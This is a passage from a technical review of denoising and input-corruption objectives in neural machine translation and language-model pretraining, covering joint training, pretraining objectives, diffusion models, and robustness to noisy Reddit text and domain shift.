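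Heavier noise should make recovery more useful, up to a point. When the noise is light, the model has little to infer, and the translation pairs may be enough to teach it. As the noise increases, the model depends more on knowing which source sentences are plausible, which recovery teaches directly. But heavier noise also removes more of the context needed to infer the missing words. In the formula of Medina Moreira and colleagues, the reward for learning what the inputs share is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.02 when 2% of the inputs are hidden, 0.13 at 15% and a maximum of 0.25 at 50%.

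The two-variable example suggests that λ should be smaller when the noise is heavy, yet Li, Rei and Specia got their best translations by raising it. Their program damaged content words in short captions. Translation requires nearly all of those words, so recovery and translation depended on the same information, whereas in the example they depend on different inputs.

This kind of competition could occur even in a wide encoder. Balestriero and LeCun found that image autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the ones useful for recognition much later, although the networks eventually have room for both. If λ is large, the encoder of a translation model trained for a fixed number of steps could likewise spend much of that time learning details of the source that the translation doesn't need.

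## Denoising unlabelled text, in joint training and in pretraining

Most of the recovery losses described so far restore source sentences from the translation pairs. But restoring a sentence doesn't require a translation, so the same kind of loss can use unlabelled text, which is much easier to find. One standard English-German benchmark has 4.5 million translated pairs and comes with 89 million untranslated German sentences.

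The extra text makes it harder to tell what the denoising loss contributes, because the model gets new sentences, new corruptions and a new objective at once. Training on more German text could make the decoder more fluent even if the encoder never learned to repair corrupted input.

One way to separate these effects is to run the denoising loss only on sentences from the translation pairs. Denoising Training, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this, so additional text can't explain any gain. It still needs the usual comparison with corruption alone. Another way is to use the same unlabelled text without denoising, typically through back-translation. A second model translates the German sentences into English, and the main model trains on the resulting pairs.

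### BART and MASS

The two best-known denoising objectives for encoder-decoder models are BART and MASS, both from 2019. In each, the encoder reads a corrupted sentence and the decoder generates the original in the same language. BART masks, drops or shuffles tokens and computes its loss over the whole sentence, while MASS masks some tokens and computes its loss only over those. If "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain" is masked to "The old bridge ▢ ▢ the heavy rain", BART's loss covers all eight words and MASS's covers only "closed after".

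In both objectives, the decoder restores the corrupted text, whereas BLISS and Token Drop put a classifier on the encoder. The decoder is therefore trained directly to generate the language it will later translate into. Researchers mostly use these two objectives for pretraining and then fine-tune the model on translation pairs.

### Crossing a translation with a damaged sentence

Pretraining helps less when there are many translation pairs. In *Self-supervised and Supervised Joint Training for Resource-rich Machine Translation*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2021) pretrained a Transformer to denoise English and German text, then fine-tuned it on the 4.5 million pairs. It scored 28.77 BLEU, against 28.70 for the same model trained from scratch. The pretrained model was ahead early in training, but its lead gradually disappeared.

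The team, which includes all three developers of the doubly adversarial method, trained on translation and denoising at the same time and added a third task that mixes the two. For English-German, the third task works as follows.

1. The program takes a translation pair and an unlabelled German sentence of similar length. The pair could be "The old bridge closed after the heavy rain" and "Die alte Brücke wurde nach dem Starkregen gesperrt". The unlabelled sentence could be "Der Zug nach Köln fährt heute nicht mehr" (the train to Cologne isn't running any more today).
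2. It masks about half of the unlabelled sentence, which gives "Der ▢ ▢ Köln fährt ▢ nicht ▢". It can also move words by up to three places.
3. At each position, it randomly takes the word from either the English sentence or the damaged German one. The result might be "Der ▢ bridge Köln fährt ▢ nicht rain".
4. The decoder has to produce a blend of "Die alte Brücke..." and "Der Zug nach...".

The blend depends on attention weights, which measure how much each input word contributes to each output word. For the word at position j of the translation, let a_j be the total weight on the English words that are still in the mixed input. Let b_j be the same total for the word at position j of the unlabelled sentence. The target then gives the two words the probabilities

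a_j / (a_j + b_j) and b_j / (a_j + b_j)

The third words here are "Brücke" and "nach". If a_3 is 0.8, because "bridge" survived, and b_3 is 0.3, the target is 73% "Brücke" and 27% "nach". The program blends the embeddings in the decoder's input in the same way.

The share of words from each sentence varies. By the printed formula, the translation pair supplies a quarter of them on average. The total loss is an unweighted sum:

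L = L_translation + L_denoising + L_crossover

The table shows the English-German results for the smaller of two model sizes.

| Training | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.70 | |
| Denoising first, then translation | 28.77 | 0.07 |
| Translation + denoising | 29.21 | 0.51 |
| Crossover between translation pairs, no unlabelled text | 29.23 | 0.53 |
| Translation + crossover, no denoising loss | 29.55 | 0.85 |
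| All three losses | 30.46 | 1.76 |

Adding the denoising loss alone accounts for 0.51 of the 1.76 points, including the effect of the new German text. The crossover gains about as much with no new text, so at least part of its benefit comes from mixing examples, much as in SeqMix. The full method gains more than the sum of those two gains, so the parts seem to reinforce each other.

The row without a denoising loss is harder to interpret because the main text describes the unlabelled sentences in this test as uncorrupted, but the appendix describes masking some of their words. If the appendix is right, Cheng and colleagues never tested crossover with clean unlabelled text, and the 0.85 points include some effect of the corruption.

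Replacing the crossover with mixup, an existing method that averages the embeddings of two sentences instead of choosing whole words, lowered the score from 30.46 to 29.67. Starting the full method from a pretrained model also lowered its score, to 29.70.

#### Larger models and back-translation

The paper's introduction describes simple joint training as not much better than translation training alone. This description fits the smaller model, but the larger model benefits more from joint training.

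| Training of the larger model | English-German | English-French |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 29.47 | 43.37 |
| Translation + MASS | 30.63 | 43.00 |
| Translation + BART | 30.88 | 44.18 |
| All three losses, with crossover | 31.60 | 45.15 |

On English-German, adding BART's objective accounts for 1.41 points of the total 2.13-point gain. On English-French, with 36 million pairs, it accounts for 0.81 of the 1.78-point gain, while MASS lowers the score. Larger models may have more capacity for a second task.

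Adding unlabelled text also helps only up to a point. The smaller model scored 29.84 with as many unlabelled sentences as translation pairs, 30.46 with five times as many and 30.22 with ten times as many.

Back-translation uses the extra text without a denoising loss. It raised the English-German score to 32.09, half a point above the crossover method, but lowered the English-French score from 43.37 to 35.90. When Cheng and colleagues used back-translated sentences as one source of corruption in their own method, the scores were 33.70 on English-German and 46.19 on English-French. The gain from unlabelled text therefore depends heavily on how the model uses it, and denoising was the safer choice on English-French.

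#### The noise tests

Cheng and colleagues also tested the full method on English sentences damaged either by dropping words or by code-switching noise, which replaces English words with their German translations, as in "The old Brücke closed after the heavy rain". The full method did better than the plain Transformer at every level of both kinds of noise, and its advantage was especially clear with code-switching.

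The crossover trains the model on inputs that mix English and German words, much like those in this test. The German words inserted in training come from an unrelated sentence, whereas those in the test have the right meaning, so the test may even be easier than training. The masks also resemble missing words, so neither result shows how the model handles kinds of noise it has not seen.

The only comparison is with a model trained on clean translation pairs. The tests include neither a model trained on a simple combination of translation and denoising nor one trained to translate corrupted sentences without a denoising loss. Either kind of training could account for much of the robustness.

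### Varying the damage in pretraining

*Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining Objectives for Machine Translation* (Baziotis, Titov and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison for an encoder loss on unlabelled text. All its models learn to reconstruct corrupted sentences through the decoder. Some also have a loss on the encoder, with the same text and type of corruption, so the comparison isolates the effect of the encoder loss.

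They pretrained small Transformers on English-German, English-Nepali and English-Sinhala. They pretrained the German models on 460 million unlabelled sentences and fine-tuned them on only about 275,000 translation pairs. For Nepali and Sinhala, they used 5 million unlabelled sentences per language and about 600,000 pairs.

The program masked 35% of the tokens in the sentences, shuffled words over short distances, or replaced 35% of the tokens with predictions from a small masked language model. These predictions fit the context, so they are harder to spot than random words. Some models trained on masked text also had a token-recovery loss, and some trained on replacements had a detection loss.

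The table gives BLEU after fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. The German columns use the 2018 news test.

| Pretraining | English-German | German-English | Nepali-English | Sinhala-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 27.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Shuffling | 31.6 | 31.7 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| Masking | 33.3 | 33.2 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Masking + token recovery | 33.4 | 33.5 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Replacement | 33.9 | 33.5 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
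| Replacement + detection | 32.9 | 32.5 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

With so few translation pairs, pretraining adds about seven points for English-German, compared with 0.07 points in the experiment with 4.5 million pairs. The two studies differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the theory that self-supervision helps most when labelled data is scarce.

The kind of damage matters much less. Even shuffling, which keeps every word in the input for the decoder to copy, gives most of the gain. Token recovery adds only 0.2 points on average across all eight test scores. Its gains are largest when translating from Nepali and Sinhala, where the encoder has less text to learn from. In another version, the encoder shares its weights with the model that supplies the replacements, so it also learns to predict masked words. This version gains 0.3 points on average over ordinary replacement.

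The detection loss lowered the average by about half a point, and moving it from the encoder's top layer to the fourth of six layers made little difference. In Token Drop, by contrast, detection added about 0.2 points, and in E2S2 it improved BART on English language tests.

A further experiment by Baziotis and colleagues suggests a reason. When they used the encoder's vectors to match German sentences with their English translations, accuracy fell in the layers approaching the detection classifier. Information about which words are fake may make the vectors more useful for judging English grammar, but it seems to make the vectors for a sentence and its translation less similar.

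#### With back-translation or no translation pairs

Pretraining helps even when back-translation uses the same unlabelled sentences, so the gain doesn't come only from seeing more text. In experiments by Baziotis and colleagues, back-translation without pretraining raised the English-German score from 26.2 to 34.8. With masking as the pretraining task, the score after back-translation was 38.3, and adding token recovery gave 38.4. Better starting models also produce better back-translations, so part of the 3.5-point gain from pretraining comes from better training data.

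Token recovery raised scores by an average of 0.3 points across all the tests with back-translation, with the largest gains in translation to and from Sinhala. Detection lowered them by about the same amount.

The results change when the model has no translation pairs and has to learn entirely from unlabelled text in both languages. The choice of corruption then changes scores by up to nine points. For German-English, masking scored 29.3, replacement 27.4 and shuffling 20.5. Adding token recovery to masking lowered scores by 0.4 or 0.5 points on each of the four tests, even though it made the encoder better at matching sentences across languages.

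#### Does the encoder or the decoder do the repair?

The recovery loss had little effect on translation, but it did help the encoder recover the original tokens. To measure this, Baziotis and colleagues froze the pretrained models and trained a linear classifier to predict the original tokens from the encoder's vectors. They measured the classifier's perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave it equally uncertain. For masked tokens in the German-English models, the recovery loss reduced perplexity from 256.5 to 91.8. The vocabulary has 60,000 tokens, so even the encoder trained without this loss had narrowed the options considerably.

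They then set the encoder's vectors at the masked positions to zero and measured how much worse the decoder became at rebuilding the sentence.

| Pretraining | Reconstruction loss | Loss with those vectors set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 1.46 | 2.69 |
| Masking + token recovery | 1.42 | 3.37 |

The two models rebuild sentences almost equally well, but the one with token recovery depends more on the encoder's predictions. The extra loss therefore moves part of the repair from the decoder to the encoder but improves the result little. This is good evidence for the redundancy argument, at least when the output is in the same language as the input and the decoder is trained on plenty of text.

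The decoder also seems to hold more of what the models gain from pretraining. In another test, Baziotis and colleagues reset one part of a pretrained model to random values, froze the rest and retrained only the reset part on translation pairs. The models recovered better after losing the pretrained encoder than after losing the decoder. A loss that mainly improves the encoder therefore improves the less important part, which may be why its effect on BLEU is so small.

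### Corruption and objective in language models

Recent experiments test corruption separately from the denoising objective at a much larger scale, using large language models that are not encoder-decoders. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, is a single stack of layers that predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns only by denoising. It trains on passages that are each masked at a random rate between 0% and 100%, and predicts the masked tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write new text, it starts with only masks and fills them in over several steps.

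Interest in diffusion models grew because they make better use of limited text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained autoregressive and diffusion models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 on new text after 50 epochs (passes over the data), and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The loss is the average of −log P per token, where P is the probability the model gives the correct token, so a difference of 0.16 means that P is typically about 17% higher for the diffusion model.

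Masking an autoregressive model's inputs while keeping its usual next-token loss is the closest equivalent to corrupting inputs without a denoising objective. Comparing this model with a diffusion model indicates how much the denoising objective might add, but the comparison is imperfect because diffusion models also attend in both directions and use far more computation.

#### How much masking alone recovers

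Three studies from 2025 disagree. In experiments by Prabhudesai and colleagues, masking did not improve the autoregressive model's loss. Training the model to predict each passage in several word orders did improve it, and with 16 orders it came close to the diffusion model. They conclude that diffusion models benefit from training on many prediction orders.

In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They trained models of about 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and common sense.

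| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.83% |
| Autoregressive, masked inputs | 47.93% |
| Diffusion | 48.08% |
| Autoregressive, stronger weight decay | 49.95% |
| Autoregressive, dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.30% |

Masking alone recovered 88% of the gain from diffusion (1.10 of 1.25 points), and the masked and diffusion models had nearly identical losses on new text. But both did much worse than two ordinary regularisers, dropout and weight decay (which slightly shrinks every weight at each training step). Neither regulariser damages the text or requires the model to restore anything.

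The third study, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a result between these two. It trained models with a billion parameters on a billion tokens for 96 epochs. Masking 10% of the autoregressive model's inputs helped substantially, but it still did much worse than the diffusion model. Heavier masking eventually made the autoregressive model collapse.

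Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for each passage from the whole range, as diffusion does, so the model trained on both lightly and heavily masked text. Ni and colleagues kept the rate fixed within each run. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid tokens by blocking attention to them, and they trained the masked models for 50 epochs but compared them with a diffusion model trained for 500. It is unclear whether any of these differences is large enough to explain the results.

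#### Strong weight decay changes the comparison

The standard autoregressive model may have been a weak baseline. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens and a 257-million-parameter model. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, diffusion had a clearly lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay and a tuned training schedule, the autoregressive model reached 3.42, while diffusion with the same weight decay reached 3.48. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on its true loss, so the two are about equal.

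In this setting, a well-regularised model trained on clean text does as well as one trained entirely to restore damaged text, which removes most of the reason to think the denoising objective has a special benefit.

Corruption still helps a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss on a masked copy x̃ of each passage:

L = L_next(x) + λ · L_next(x̃)

This lowered the loss in every matched pair of runs, by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. A reduction of 0.03 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 3%. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, matching the gain would take about 1.3 times as much text. The method requires an extra pass through the model at each step, so it makes sense only when text is scarcer than computing power.

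The improvement is somewhat related to robustness, since the largest gains often came on easy tokens that followed confusing text, such as common words and punctuation after rare names, broken words, mixed scripts or messy web text. The results on ordinary benchmarks are less informative. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 10.2 points, but it started at 45.1%, which is worse than guessing.

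Weight decay may also explain the much larger gains reported in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That study trained a small model on 75 million tokens with a weight decay of only 0.033.

| Training | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 15% replaced with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |

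Random replacement beats masking, probably because it doesn't mark which tokens were corrupted. The best result, 3.805, came from combining lighter random replacement with two other prediction tasks, in which the model sometimes predicts text backwards or predicts a token further ahead. The best corruption alone achieves 83% of that gain.

#### The point at which training stops

How useful corruption looks can depend on when researchers measure the loss. Shin and Kim trained models on ten kinds of text and recorded both the lowest loss during training and the loss at the end (*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, 2026). By the end, the models had gone through most of the data sets about 22 times and were badly overfitted.

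On Korean web text, replacing 15% of the input tokens lowered the final loss by 0.93 but the lowest loss by only 0.06. On Japanese, the reductions were 1.14 and 0.09. The final loss fell on nine of the ten kinds of text, although the improvement was statistically significant on only six. Replacement slightly raised the lowest loss on program code.

They explain this by the smoothing effect that Xie and colleagues found in older language models. Pulling the predictions towards average word frequencies reduces accuracy somewhat from the start, but it limits the harm from memorising once the model has seen the same text many times. In an artificial language with abundant data, where memorising wasn't a problem, replacement only increased the loss, by 0.02 to 0.05.

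Surprisingly, models trained with replacement memorised more in tests on a small amount of the artificial language. They reproduced more training passages word for word, even though they usually did better on new text.

In translation experiments too, corruption may look useful after a fixed number of training steps mainly because the plain model has trained for too long. Choosing the best checkpoint of each model would remove much of that advantage, so a fair test of a recovery loss also needs the same stopping rule for all models.

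These language-model results may overstate what corrupting the source sentence can do in translation. A language model's input is the text it has produced so far, so corrupting it resembles corrupting the decoder's input. In the ablation of the doubly adversarial method, corrupting the decoder's input helped far more than corrupting the source alone.

*Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) suggests that random masking isn't necessarily the best choice. Its method mainly masks tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, which delays the collapse that comes with repeated training on scarce text.

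### Denoising in current encoder-decoder models

Recent encoder-decoder models still use denoising, but some no longer begin training with it. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes T5Gemma, which initializes its encoder and most of its decoder by copying layers from Gemma, an autoregressive language model. Further training then adapts the two halves to work together, so denoising is at most a later stage of training.

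The developers tried two objectives for this stage. In prefix language modelling, the encoder reads the beginning of a clean passage and the decoder writes the rest. *Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) summarises the other objective, UL2, as a mixture of three tasks. One removes short spans, another removes very large parts of the text, and the third is prefix language modelling, so UL2 trains partly on uncorrupted input.

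T5Gemma combined prefix language modelling with distillation, in which a model learns to match the output probabilities of a stronger one, so its comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. Its successor, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), uses UL2 without distillation. *T5Gemma 2* argues that the benefit of distillation depends heavily on the capacities of the two models, and it omits distillation because of the overhead of loading the extra data. This choice was partly practical, so it is weak evidence about whether restoring text is better than continuing it.

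Prefix language modelling and UL2 also differ in both the corruption and the target, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. An experiment could separate them by giving the encoder a corrupted beginning of a text and training the decoder to produce only the clean continuation. The model would then have to handle the corruption but not repair it.

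## Unfamiliar noise and changes of domain

Most of the noise tests so far damaged the test sentences in much the same way as the training sentences. Real users make other mistakes, and they write about subjects that the training text may not cover. A little evidence suggests that recovery losses help with unseen noise. The correction loss of Li, Rei and Specia added about a point when a program blanked out words in the test sentences, a kind of noise absent from training. But this was still artificial damage to ordinary photo captions.

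### What changes between training and use

To translate a damaged sentence x̃ well, a model has to weigh up the possible originals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each original x is

P(x|x̃) ∝ P(x) · P(x̃|x)

where P(x) is how common the sentence is in this kind of text and P(x̃|x) is how likely the damage is to turn x into x̃. The model also needs P(y|x), the probability of each translation y of the original.

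If a program adds the same random token noise in training and testing, all three quantities stay the same. Natural user errors change P(x̃|x). A program may replace "closed" with "piano", but people write "closd", confuse "their" with "they're" or leave out a word. The sentence they meant to write can still be ordinary.

A new domain changes the distribution of inputs, P(x), and sometimes also the distribution of outputs for a given input, P(y|x). On Reddit, for example, "sub" usually means one of the site's communities, so it needs a different translation there than elsewhere. Because the writer has made no mistake, a model's ability to repair corrupted input doesn't help.

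A recovery loss could do harm in a new domain, because it teaches the encoder which words are probable in the training text. If the training noise was random replacement, the encoder learns to treat very improbable words as damage, and it would treat many correct words from an unfamiliar field the same way. In the German-English data of Müller and colleagues, 2.4% of the words in the medical test set never occurred in the medical training text, compared with 9% to 20% in the other four domains. The denoising decoder of Zhou and colleagues made this kind of mistake when it wrongly changed usernames.

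Even robustness to several kinds of unseen artificial noise may not carry over to real text. Niu and colleagues also tested their models trained with random word splits on unusual capitalization, which the training noise did not include. They changed about half of the English test sentences to all capitals, all lower case or title case. The ordinary English-French model kept 84% of its BLEU score, and the model trained with random splits kept 94%. With misspellings, they kept 82% and 88% respectively. On Reddit posts, however, the model trained with random splits scored 33.4, slightly below the ordinary model's 34.2. Niu and colleagues suggest that their 22 million training pairs may already contain the common misspellings.

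### What the MTNT benchmark contains

For *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese and had professionals translate them. To select noisy comments, they compared each one with a large body of ordinary training text. English and French comments had to contain at least one word missing from that text. Comments in all three languages had to contain at least one line that was less probable, under a language model trained on that text, than 99% of the text's sentences. They then discarded the most extreme comments, such as pictures made of characters. The dataset has about 1,000 test sentences for each language direction, plus 36,058 English-French and 19,161 French-English training pairs.

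This procedure selects comments that differ from ordinary training text for any reason, so it favours unfamiliar style as well as errors. Michel and Neubig counted 2.2 spelling errors, 0.6 grammar errors, 0.3 emojis and 0.2 profanities per 100 English words in MTNT, compared with 0.2 spelling errors per 100 words in a standard news test set. Still, about 97 in 100 English words in MTNT have none of these four features.

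One French comment reads "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" Michel and Neubig's model began its translation with "I do not know what is going on in the metro". Every French word is spelt correctly, and the difficulty is the colloquial sentence structure.

Fine-tuning on the Reddit training pairs raised BLEU by 8.0 points for English-French and 7.0 for French-English, but the model still mistranslated this comment. Michel and Neubig conclude that noisy text needs more than domain adaptation, partly because its spelling and grammar are less consistent. Their test of adaptation was rather weak, because they went through the training pairs only once and started from a recurrent network trained on about 2.2 million pairs.

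### What won the 2019 robustness task

The WMT 2019 robustness task used new Reddit test sets of 1,111 to 1,401 sentences, collected in the same way. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 submissions from 11 teams. The winning systems improved on the baseline by up to 22.3 BLEU points.

Helcl, Libovický and Popel (2019), in *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task*, trained a large Transformer on 41 million translation pairs and back-translated news. They left out a collection of comments from news sites because they considered it too noisy. The winners, Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, used the same architecture and added several techniques aimed at Reddit. The table shows BLEU scores on the French-English competition test.

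| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Baseline, recurrent network | 25.6 |
| Helcl and colleagues, large Transformer | 42.6 |
| + fine-tuning on Reddit posts | 44.8 |
| Bérard and colleagues, large Transformer | 40.9 |
| + Reddit posts and source tags | 45.0 |
| + back-translation and imitated errors | 47.0 |
| + ensemble of four models | 47.9 |

A strong general system with no training on noise or Reddit posts beat the baseline by 17.0 points. It also beat the baseline by 14.0 points on ordinary news, so most of the gain came from better translation in general. Fine-tuning on Reddit posts then added only 2.2 points. The way the data was split may have limited this gain. Helcl and colleagues noticed that the MTNT training and validation sentences seem to come from one alphabetically sorted file. All the validation sentences begin with "Y" or a later letter, so the training set has almost no sentences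 that begin with "You".

Cleaning the training data helped Bérard and colleagues more than adding noise did. Some of their web-crawled pairs were misaligned, and others had a copy of the French in place of the English. A model trained on the unfiltered data hallucinated (produced text unrelated to the source) for 46 of 1,022 Reddit sentences and output French for 126. Filtering by language and sentence length reduced the hallucinations to 10 and the French outputs to 0, and raised BLEU from 34.4 to 39.6 on the original MTNT test.

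The source tags mark where each training sentence comes from, so the model can learn each source's style separately. The tags and the Reddit pairs together added 4.1 points on the competition test and none on news, as one would expect from domain adaptation.

To imitate real errors, Bérard and colleagues looked for misspelt variants of known words in Reddit posts and wrote rules for common confusions such as "your" and "you're". They tested these errors only together with back-translation, and the combination added 2.0 points in French-English (9% of the total gain over the baseline) and 0.2 points in English-Japanese.

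The team behind the two-decoder model came fifth in French-English, with 32.3 BLEU. Li and colleagues likewise attribute the entry's improvement to the added data. They also suggest that future competitions measure the effects of noise separately from the effects of a change in the type of text.

Broader training data could help nearly as much as all these techniques. Niu and colleagues' ordinary French-English model was smaller than the winning ones and wasn't trained on Reddit posts, but its 22 million training pairs included film subtitles and web text. Ignoring capitalization, it scored 45.8 on the 2019 test, while the winning ensemble scored 48.8 on the leaderboard that Li and Specia reproduce. Subtitles contain a lot of informal speech, which probably helped.

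### Rebuilding the source from the translation

None of the systems in the table had a recovery loss. Müller and colleagues did test one, in a setting with a large change of domain and no added noise. Their reconstruction loss has the model translate a source sentence x into ŷ and then penalises it if it can't recover x from ŷ:

L_reconstruction = −log P(x|ŷ)

Recovering the source is harder when the translation omits or invents content. The loss therefore favors translations that keep the content, whereas token recovery trains the encoder to repair its input. Choosing discrete words normally blocks the gradient, so the method uses an approximation that lets the gradient pass back through the sampled translation.

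The same network has to translate in both directions. Müller and colleagues first trained this two-way network with the ordinary loss and then continued training with reconstruction added, so the proper control is the two-way network without reconstruction. The table gives BLEU scores for German-English models trained on medical text and German-Romansh models trained on 100,000 pairs of legal text and press releases. The new domain for Romansh is blogs.

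| Training | Medical | Four new domains | Law | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 61.5 | 11.7 | 52.5 | 18.9 |
| Both directions | 61.4 | 11.7 | 52.8 | 19.6 |
| Both directions + reconstruction | 61.5 | 12.5 | 53.4 | 21.2 |
| One direction, distillation | 61.1 | 13.1 | 52.5 | 19.3 |

Reconstruction adds 0.8 and 1.6 points in the new domains but only 0.1 and 0.6 in the familiar ones, as one would want from a method for domain robustness. The gain is still tiny compared with that from suitable data, since training on all five domains raised the German-English average to 35.4. Distillation, here retraining the model on its own translations of the training text, does better than reconstruction in German-English and worse in Romansh.

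BLEU does not measure much of what goes wrong in a new domain. An older statistical system averaged 11.8 BLEU on the four new domains, almost the same as the neural model's average. The lead researcher rated a sample of 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced each translation. In the new domains, 35% of the neural model's translations were hallucinations, compared with 4% of the statistical system's. The neural model's hallucination rate in the medical domain was only 2%.

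With reconstruction, the rate in new domains fell to 29%. In one German sentence, Turkey's production is 1.3% of China's. The ordinary model translated this as "1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". The model with reconstruction translated the comparison correctly but rendered the country's name as "thekei".

The drop from 35% to 29% is encouraging but uncertain. If the samples were independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The ratings also didn't include the two-way network without reconstruction, so part of the drop could come from training in both directions. The translations kept more of the source's content but became less fluent.

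Minimum risk training has also reduced hallucinations, without using reconstruction. In this method, the model generates whole translations and learns to favour those that score well against the reference. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that it lowered the number of hallucinations by up to 21%, compared with 17% for reconstruction.

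### Denoising and back-translation with the wrong text

Unlabelled text might make a model more robust to new domains, but the text also comes from a particular domain. In *When Does Monolingual Data Help Multilingual Translation*, Baziotis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when that domain differs from the test domain. They trained models to translate between English and about 50 other languages. Some models also learned to restore masked Wikipedia text with the MASS objective. Others trained on back-translations of the same text, to control for the extra data.

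The table gives average COMET scores at three model sizes. The mixed test comes from the same varied sources as the translation pairs, mainly news for the larger languages and talks for the smaller ones, so of the two kinds of training data, only the Wikipedia text differs from it in domain. The medical test differs from both.

| Test and model size | Translation pairs only | + denoising | + back-translation |
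|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 90 million parameters | 74.9 | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Mixed, 370 million | 78.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Mixed, 1.6 billion | 80.3 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| Medical, 90 million | 72.9 | 72.6 | 76.4 |
| Medical, 370 million | 76.7 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| Medical, 1.6 billion | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

Denoising lowers the smallest model's score on the mixed test but raises the largest model's by 1.9 points, slightly more than back-translation does. Baziotis and colleagues suggest that small models devote most of their capacity to the translation pairs and have little left for a task as different as denoising. Back-translated pairs resemble ordinary translation, so even a small model can use them. Cheng, Wang and colleagues also found that their larger model gained more from denoising.

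On medical text, back-translation stays ahead at every model size. At 1.6 billion parameters, it leads by 1.6 points on COMET and by 5.3 on BLEU (31.7 against 26.4), though Baziotis and colleagues warn that COMET may be less reliable for languages with little data. Wikipedia contains plenty of medical writing, which may be why back-translation works so well here even though the test has a different style.

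Back-translation is also more sensitive than denoising to the choice of text, so it gains more when the extra text suits the test but is riskier when it doesn't. Replacing part of the Wikipedia text with news and web pages raised the 370-million-parameter model's BLEU on a news test from 21.2 to 23.2 with back-translation, but only from 19.5 to 19.8 with denoising. When the 370-million-parameter models translated from English on the mixed test, back-translated Wikipedia text lowered the scores for most languages with small or medium amounts of data.

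Few of these results suggest that training a model to restore damaged text makes it especially robust to new domains. For example, denoising did not beat back-translation on the medical test, where both methods used the same sentences.

### Typos and tweets in larger models

Larger models have improved robustness to typos more than any special loss has. Peters and Martins compared OPUS, a family of conventional models for single language pairs, with the multilingual model NLLB and two language models, Tower and GPT-3.5. The table shows their English-German results. The middle columns give the estimated number of COMET points each model would lose if every word contained the error.

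| Model | Clean COMET | Letters swapped | Letter dropped | Wrong key | Errors in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.6 | 73.6 | 69.4 | 74.1 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 87.8 | 22.5 | 22.1 | 26.2 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 88.2 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 28.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 1.2 |

The last column comes from a separate test that does what MTNT cannot, because it includes a cleaned version of every tweet. About 7% of the words in the English tweets are non-standard. The models translated both versions, and a neural metric rated each translation against the clean tweet without needing a human reference:

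loss = quality(clean tweet, translation of clean tweet) − quality(clean tweet, translation of noisy tweet)

Both versions have the same subject and style, so the difference reflects only the non-standard words. These words lowered the performance of OPUS more than five times as much as that of GPT-3.5. The models rank in the same order as they did for swapped letters, so in this case artificial typos predicted robustness to natural errors, at least across very different models.

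On MTNT, where the style is unfamiliar too, the differences are smaller and training data from the right source helps a lot. In English-French, OPUS scored 77.5 COMET and NLLB, which is 14 times as large, scored 79.2. Fine-tuning OPUS on the Reddit training pairs raised its score to 79.4, slightly above NLLB's. Tower and GPT-3.5 scored higher still without this fine-tuning, at 80.7 and 81.3.

The newest of these models dates from early 2024. Current language models are far more capable, so ordinary typos probably harm their performance even less. But they can still fail on corrupted text of a kind that people rarely produce. In the 2025 experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, invisible characters more than halved a language model's accuracy on mathematics problems. Robustness to common errors may depend on training on many examples of them.

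### What scale may be supplying

Peters and Martins also tested M2M, which has 1.2 billion parameters, and a version of NLLB with 1.3 billion. With swapped letters, the smaller NLLB did about as well as the full one, while M2M lost nearly as much as OPUS. M2M and the smaller NLLB are both multilingual and similar in size, so neither property alone explains these results.

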